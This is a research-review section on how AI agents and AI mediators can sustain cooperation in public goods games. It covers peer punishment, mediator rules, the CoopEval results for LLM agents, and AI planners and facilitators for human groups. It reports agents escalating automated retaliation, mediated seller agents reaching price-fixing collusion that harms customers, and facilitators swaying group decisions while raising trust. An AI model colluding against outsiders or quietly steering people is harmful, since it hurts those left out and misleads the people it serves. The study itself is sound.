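Members need to see who contributed what before they can punish the right person. Visibility alone is not enough, since the machine penalty remained when Makovi and colleagues showed individual contributions but did not allow sanctions. The record should also show which principal each AI agent acts for. Otherwise, a principal could replace a heavily fined agent with a new one, or spread the same behaviour over ten agents that each look harmless. This advice comes from reasoning about incentives, and none of these experiments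 tested it.

The case for penalizing principals also rests mostly on reasoning. The evidence from von Schenk and colleagues supports it only indirectly, by showing that people treat a machine differently when a person receives its earnings. In a shared online service, the operator could reduce a user's allowance for the next day whenever the user's agents exceed a published limit. The operator should send the user a notice that explains the reduction and how to change the agent's instructions. Suspension is better than a fine for an agent that has no principal, or whose principal doesn't react, because it stops the harm whatever the agent's objective is. The market simulation is consistent with this, but a single run is weak evidence.

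The cost of punishing should also fall on somebody when the punisher is an AI agent. If the agent pays with tokens that nobody would have received anyway, it has no reason to hold back. This could help, because the agent can credibly threaten to punish every free rider. But it also removes the main restraint on excessive fines, so the operator should set the amounts in advance.

Copies of one model may all punish the same member. If three copies each assign five points to a free rider who gained 12 tokens, the free rider is fined 45 tokens and the copies spend 15, when 5 would have been enough. Letting only one agent punish in each round, or capping the total fine per member, prevents this.

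Automated retaliation needs a stricter limit. If two agents each return every punishment point they receive, a single point assigned by mistake will lead them to destroy 4 tokens every round for the rest of the game. If they return two points for each one, the tenth punishment is 512 points, and fast agents could reach it before a person noticed. Nikiforakis showed that retaliation destroys cooperation among people, but Teo found almost none among Qwen 2.5 agents, so the danger comes mainly from instructions to retaliate. The simplest safeguard is to let agents punish low contributions but not other punishments, and to send disputes about fines to a person.

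## Having an AI mediator act for those who join

Peer punishment deters free riders by destroying tokens. A mediator, which contributes on behalf of the group members who join it, can deter free riding without fines, because a member who stays out may lose the others' contributions.

The game theorists Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz developed the idea, most fully in a 2009 paper. Tennenholtz, in *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* (2008), describes the mediator as a reliable party that cannot force anyone to do anything. In his example, a mediator offers to cooperate for both players in a prisoner's dilemma if both join, and to defect for a player who joins alone. If both join, each earns 4 instead of the 1 they would get if both defected. A player who stays out and defects would earn 6 against a cooperator, but earns 1 if the other player joins, because the mediator defects for that player.

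Formally, a mediator consists of the messages that members may send it and a plan for every possible set of senders. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) explain in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that one message ("I join") is enough to achieve any stable outcome that a more complicated mediator could. Monderer and Tennenholtz also proved that when all members are in the same position, some mediator can always make the best outcome for the group stable.

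### A three-member example

In the public goods game used in *CoopEval*, three members each have one token, and the pot grows by half, so each contributed token returns 0.5 to every member.

| Members who contribute | Each contributor earns | Each member who keeps the token earns |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | – |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 | – | 1 |

Suppose the mediator contributes for everyone if all three members join, and otherwise keeps the joiners' tokens for them. If all three join, each earns 1.5. A member who leaves to keep their token earns 1, because the mediator then keeps the other two tokens as well. Joining is therefore stable. It also carries no risk, because if someone else refuses to join, a member who joined earns the same as if they had kept the token themselves.

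Now suppose the mediator contributes whenever at least two players join. A member who leaves the full group earns 2 instead of 1.5, so someone will want to leave. The remaining two then earn 1 each, the same as if nobody had contributed. Joining never earns a player more than staying out and keeping the token, and sometimes earns less.

Under the strict rule, members also don't gain by leaving together. In the usual game with four members, full cooperation pays 32 tokens each. Three members who left and contributed among themselves would earn only 24 each, and two would earn 16. Tennenholtz reports more generally that, in games whose members are all in the same position, a mediator can make the best outcome safe against any pair leaving together if the number of members is divisible by 2. The outcome can be safe against any three if the number is divisible by 6, any four if it is divisible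 by 24, and any five if it is divisible by 120, which in theory would cover Israel's 120-member parliament.

### The price of one refusal

Under the strict rule, a single refusal ends cooperation for everyone. In the three-member game, this lowers the group's total from 4.5 to 3. Under the looser rule, the total would be 4, and the member who refused would get the extra 1.

Selfish people have good reason to join a strict mediator because they earn more by joining than by keeping their tokens. Refusals are more likely to come from people who misunderstand or distrust the offer, and from programs that follow a fixed contribution rule and cannot respond to an offer. Mixed populations may contain many of both. If each member independently joins with 95% probability, all members join in 81% of groups of four but in only 4% of groups of 64.

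A compromise is to contribute less after a refusal instead of nothing. The table applies this to the usual four-member game.

| Members who join | Mediator contributes for each joiner | Each joiner earns | A member who stays out and keeps everything earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 32 | – |
| 3 | 9 | 21.8 | 30.8 |
| 2 or fewer | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The fourth member still earns more by joining (32 against 30.8), and the other three don't lose everything if that member refuses. The group then earns about 96 tokens, compared with 80 under the strict rule. The most that the mediator can contribute after one refusal without making refusal profitable is:

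share of endowment = (multiplier − 1) ÷ (marginal return × (N − 1))

The multiplier is the factor by which the pot grows, and N is the number of members. In the usual game, the share is 0.6 ÷ 1.2, or half of the endowment, so contributing 9 of 20 tokens is just within the limit.

Ivanov and colleagues showed that a mediator can learn such a rule by trial and error. In their three-member game the pot doubles, so the formula gives a share of 75%. They trained simple learning agents, each rewarded only for its own earnings, alongside one of two mediators. One mediator maximised only the joiners' total earnings. It contributed whenever at least two agents joined, and the third learned to exploit the other two. The other mediator had to ensure that, on average, joiners earned at least as much as they would by staying out, and agents who stayed out earned no more than they would by joining. When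 two agents joined, it contributed 77% of the time, close to the calculated 75%.

The next table shows the agents' earnings on a scale where 0 means that nobody contributes and 1 means that everybody does.

| Agents | Multiplier | No mediator | Mediator that maximises joiners' total | Mediator with the two conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
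| 25 | 5 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.82 |

In the two larger groups, contributing benefits the joiners only if at least six have joined. Agents may rarely have seen that many join while they were still learning, which could explain why the simple mediator failed there.

A low multiplier makes refusals much more damaging in a large group. In the group of 25, where the pot grows fivefold, the mediator needs to cut contributions by only about a sixth after one refusal. In the groups of 64 that Willis and colleagues studied, where the pot doubles, it would have to halve contributions after one refusal and roughly halve them again after each further one. After three refusals, it could contribute only an eighth of each joiner's endowment.

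An operator could instead set a lower threshold, such as 48 joiners out of 64. With exactly 48, each joiner earns 1.5 but would earn only 1 by leaving, so they all have a reason to stay. The other 16 earn 2.5 each without contributing. This rule still works if 16 refuse, but it gives members a reason to compete to be among those 16.

Members can also commit to the mediator for several rounds at a time. Ivanov and colleagues tested this in a ten-turn game where contributions compounded, because agents could contribute half of what they had accumulated. When three agents could leave on any turn, the mediator with the two conditions scored 0.48 on the same scale. When they had to decide once for all ten turns, it scored 0.99, and even the simpler mediator scored 0.96. Compounding explains much of the difference. An agent that stays out while the other two contribute for ten turns ends with about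 16 units, compared with 58 if all three contribute. In a game without compounding, the gain from free riding repeats every round, so a longer commitment wouldn't make free riding less attractive.

### How language models used a mediator

*CoopEval* was the first study to offer LLM agents a mediator. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The experimenters told each agent to maximise its own points. They tested every combination of these six models three times and recorded more than 50,000 decisions.

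The agents played four games: the public goods game, a prisoner's dilemma, a trust game and a traveller's dilemma. In the trust game, one player invests money with another, who may keep the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5, and the one with the lower price gains customers at the other's expense.

The experimenters compared mediation with three other ways of supporting cooperation:

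- **Repetition.** The same agents meet again with a probability of 80% after each round, and see what happened in the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Agents change partners every round but see their new partners' recent history. In a fuller version, they also see the history of those partners' earlier partners.
- **Contracts.** Agents can agree to payments between them that depend on what each one does. A contract takes effect only if everyone signs.

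The table shows average earnings, where 0 is what agents earn if all defect and 1 is what they earn if all cooperate. The public goods column is rescaled from the game's own payoffs. The last column shows what happened in a simulated population where models with higher earnings became more common.

| | All four games | Public goods game only | All four games, after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
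| Reputation, fuller version | 0.23 | 0.10 | – |
| Reputation | 0.32 | 0.17 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

Mediation worked much better than having no mechanism, but in the public goods game it achieved less than half of the possible gain, and contracts did nearly twice as well.

A theorem in *CoopEval* makes these differences surprising. Suppose a game has a stable outcome, such as universal free riding, and another outcome that everyone would prefer. By the theorem, players who care only about their own earnings can reach the better outcome with mediation or contracts, and have no reason to depart from it at any stage. The same is true of repetition and the fuller version of reputation, provided the game is likely enough to continue. But universal free riding remains stable too. For example, a player gains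 nothing by joining a mediator if nobody else joins. The theorem therefore shows that cooperation is possible under each mechanism, and the experiment measures how often these models achieve it.

### Why some agents did not join

The agents designed the mediator themselves. Each proposed a rule stating, for every possible number of joiners, whether the mediator would contribute or keep the joiners' tokens. The agents then voted, approving as many proposals as they liked, and the experimenters picked at random among those with the most votes. Finally, each agent decided whether to contribute its token, keep it or join the winning mediator. It could also assign a probability to each option.

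In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80 to 89% of the proposals made it stable for everyone to join. The rate was about 22% lower in the public goods game, where GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 often proposed rules that failed. At least one proposal won every agent's approval 70 to 90% of the time in all but two settings, one of which was mediation in the public goods game. A person who knows the strict rule could have supplied it, so the score of 0.47 partly reflects how hard it is to design a mediator and agree on it.

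Even with a good rule, GPT-4o and Qwen did not join consistently. GPT-4o sometimes identified joining as its best option but still spread its probability over several actions to "stay unpredictable". Under a strict mediator, unpredictability only risks ending cooperation, though it can help in games like rock-paper-scissors. Across the four games, the Claude and Gemini models earned about 0.86 with mediation, while Qwen earned 0.58 and GPT-4o 0.24.

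Contracts depend less than mediators do on every agent making the right choice in the final round. Suppose all three members of the public goods group sign a contract under which anyone who keeps their token pays 1 to the others. Each member then earns 0.5 more by contributing than by keeping the token, whatever the others do, so if one agent makes an odd choice, the rest still do better by contributing. Agents in *CoopEval* also accepted winning contracts more often than they joined winning mediators.

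However, contracts can move large sums between members. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point it would have earned if nobody had contributed, while Qwen averaged 1.78. These averages varied widely between the three repetitions. The experimenters describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. Operators who use contracts should cap the payments. Contracts work only where members can pay one another.

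Reputation did badly partly because the agents did not reward good behaviour. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. They defected 80 to 100% of the time against partners who had just defected. Giving agents more history generally did not help.

Selection favoured cooperation under mediation, whereas it favours free riders in an ordinary public goods game. With a strict mediator, an agent that refuses to join and keeps its token earns 1, and so does everyone else in its group. Members of groups where everyone joins earn 1.5. Models that join reliably therefore earn more on average and become more common. By the end, a GPT-4o agent would have earned only 0.25 on the scale, while the population earned 1.00. This is encouraging for operators who choose among models, but such selection cannot replace the people in a mixed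 group who refuse to join.

Stronger models than these are now available. An instruction to maximise points also makes the benefit of joining unusually clear, so agents with vaguer goals might respond differently.

### Planners and facilitators for groups of people

A third party can also change incentives without acting for anyone. Tennenholtz gives an example with two users and two service providers. A user alone on the fast provider earns 6, and one alone on the slow provider earns 4, but if they share a provider, each earns half as much. A mediator promises to pay user 1 a bonus of 10 if both choose the fast provider, and user 2 a bonus of 10 if both choose the slow one. Whatever the other does, user 1 now does best by choosing the fast provider and user 2 by choosing the slow one. They therefore choose different providers, and the mediator doesn't have to pay either bonus.

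This could help spread requests across servers, but it can't secure full contribution in a public goods game for free. Promises cost nothing only when the desired outcome is already stable without them, and full contribution is not. Recommendations are similarly limited because, as *CoopEval* points out, they leave free riding the most profitable choice for a selfish player.

Most AI systems tested with groups of people have instead been planners, which change the rules, the connections between people or the division of resources. Their decisions can affect people who never agreed to them.

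Two experiments found large gains from changing who interacts with whom. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) had 1,024 people play a public goods game in 64 networks, some of which included simple bots. When the bots intervened in people's choice of partners, cooperation rose from a baseline of 60.4% to 79.4% at the end. This increased cooperation more than adding bots that played tit for tat.

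McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, trained an AI planner to recommend which connections people should make or break. Groups with the planner finished with a cooperation rate of 77.7%, compared with 42.8% in groups whose connections never changed. Part of that gap may come from being able to change connections at all, rather than from the planner's recommendations. The planner moved defectors into small, highly cooperative neighbourhoods, whereas earlier strategies had tried to separate them from cooperators. Its approach would make sense if many defectors were conditional cooperators who expected little from others.

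In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) used an AI to decide how to divide the pot. Players started with unequal amounts and afterwards voted between the AI's method and one designed by people. The AI's method reduced the initial inequality, penalised free riders and won the majority vote. The AI was trained to win votes, so this result is stronger evidence that people can accept an AI's rule than that the rule raises contributions.

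Control over the division matters because it can remove the incentive to free ride. If the usual pot, multiplied by 1.6, is shared in proportion to contributions, each contributed token returns 1.6 tokens to the person who gave it, so people earn more by contributing than by free riding. But this works only where the planner can withhold the benefit from people who don't contribute, which it can't do with clean air or an orderly queue.

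In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem* (2025), Koster and colleagues trained a planner to decide how much of a shared resource each player received. Players could return some of it with interest or keep it all. The planner was more generous when the resource was plentiful and temporarily gave less to people who had kept too much. It produced a larger and more equally shared surplus than the simpler methods the researchers compared it with. They then wrote a similar rule that people could understand, and players preferred it to the original planner.

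A group can cooperate more and still earn less. He, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased third-party bots lead to a tradeoff between cooperation and social payoffs*, simulated prisoner's dilemmas on a grid where players copy neighbours who earn more. Bots that lowered the earnings of every player next to them could raise cooperation, because they hurt defectors more than clusters of cooperators. In an easy version of the dilemma, bots filling a tenth of the grid were enough to keep cooperation high, but total earnings fell as the number of bots grew. When any player could meet any other, the bots did not raise cooperation. An operator who judges a planner only by its cooperation rate could leave the group poorer.

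Facilitators have even less control than planners, since they only take part in the discussion. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, tested them with 879 people in groups of three. Each group had five minutes to decide by text chat how to divide a donation budget among three charities, and repeated this twice with other charities. In one experiment, three language models took turns as the facilitator. In the other, Gemini 2.5 Flash used one of two facilitation strategies in some rounds, and the other rounds had no facilitator.

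The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but they did change some decisions, moving the share given to particular charities by up to 5.5 percentage points, or $55 of a $1,000 budget. Participants preferred having a facilitator, mainly because they felt it made the discussion more inclusive, yet neither surveys nor transcripts showed more equal participation. Because participants could not keep any of the money, the experiment cannot show whether a facilitator would reduce free riding.

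### Trust and refusal

Participants in the experiment by Parisi and colleagues reported more trust in the process under the same conditions in which facilitators had influenced the result. Trust is therefore a poor test of whether a mediator is neutral. A better test is to compare what the mediator did with the rule it announced.

That comparison is easy if the rule is a short table and a simple program applies it. A language model could explain the offer and answer questions, but it shouldn't decide each contribution, because members would then have to predict its judgement. Members also need to be able to check the number of joiners. Joining a strict mediator is risk-free only if it keeps everyone's tokens when someone refuses to join. If it miscounts and contributes for only one member of the three-member group, that member earns 0.5 instead of 1. Ivanov and colleagues assume a central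 mediator that everyone trusts, and mention cryptography as a possible alternative.

Members may also have good reason to refuse a mediator that follows its rule perfectly. In another game studied by Ivanov and colleagues, two players earn 1 each by defecting and 2 each by cooperating, but player 2 can also make a sacrifice that gives player 1 a payoff of 5 and leaves player 2 with 0. A mediator that maximised the total payoff chose the sacrifice, so player 2 learned to refuse to join and both players earned 1. When the mediator also had to make joining worthwhile for each player, it chose mutual cooperation about 60% of the time and the sacrifice about 40%, and both players almost always joined.

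Under this second rule, player 2 earns about 1.2 on average and player 1 about 3.2. Agents that care only about their own earnings accept such a deal, but people who dislike unequal earnings might prefer to refuse and get 1 each. If one member would gain far more than another, an operator should therefore consider a less profitable rule that splits the gains more evenly.

*Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) proposes a different protection for members. Each player chooses an action and says whether the mediator may change it, and the mediator makes only changes that leave no joining player worse off. In one example, players reserve places at restaurants, and the mediator moves one of them to a restaurant with spare capacity, which benefits two players and harms no one who joined. This rule makes joining safer but doesn't by itself deter free riding.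 In the usual four-member game, if the mediator contributed for three joiners, each would earn 24 tokens instead of 20, so the rule would allow it, but the member who stayed out would earn 44.

None of these experiments offered the same mediator to people and LLM agents in one group. Many people would probably hesitate to join, because most of those who had used a delegate in the collective-risk game said they would rather play for themselves next time. But in the experiment by Gürerk and colleagues, most people avoided the group with sanctions at first and later moved there. An operator should therefore repeat the offer after people have seen some results, and let them leave between games. While people are still deciding, a graded rule is safer than a strict one, because under a strict rule a few cautious people would end cooperation for everyone.

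### Agreements that harm outsiders

A mediator that works well for its members can harm everyone else. In the traveller's dilemma in *CoopEval*, for example, the two players are sellers, and "full cooperation" means that both charge the highest price. Mediation raised their average earnings from about 2.2 to 4.0 points out of 5, and contracts raised them to 4.1. The benchmark counts this as success, although the sellers' customers would consider it price fixing. The experimenters warn that their methods could support collusion.

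Shared services create similar risks. If the assistants of a few large customers join a mediator that limits their requests, all other users get faster service. If the mediator instead times their requests to take all the capacity as soon as it becomes free, the members gain and everyone else waits longer. The members would be cooperating with one another in both cases, so a record of how many joined would not distinguish them.

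The operator should therefore estimate the effect on outsiders before approving a mediator's rule, and measure it once the mediator is running. In the shared service, that means comparing waiting times for non-members before and after the mediator starts. A graded rule may leave those who refuse to join with less than they would have earned by joining, to deter free riding. Customers, other users and anyone else never invited to join have not refused, so the rule should not leave them worse off than they were without the mediator.
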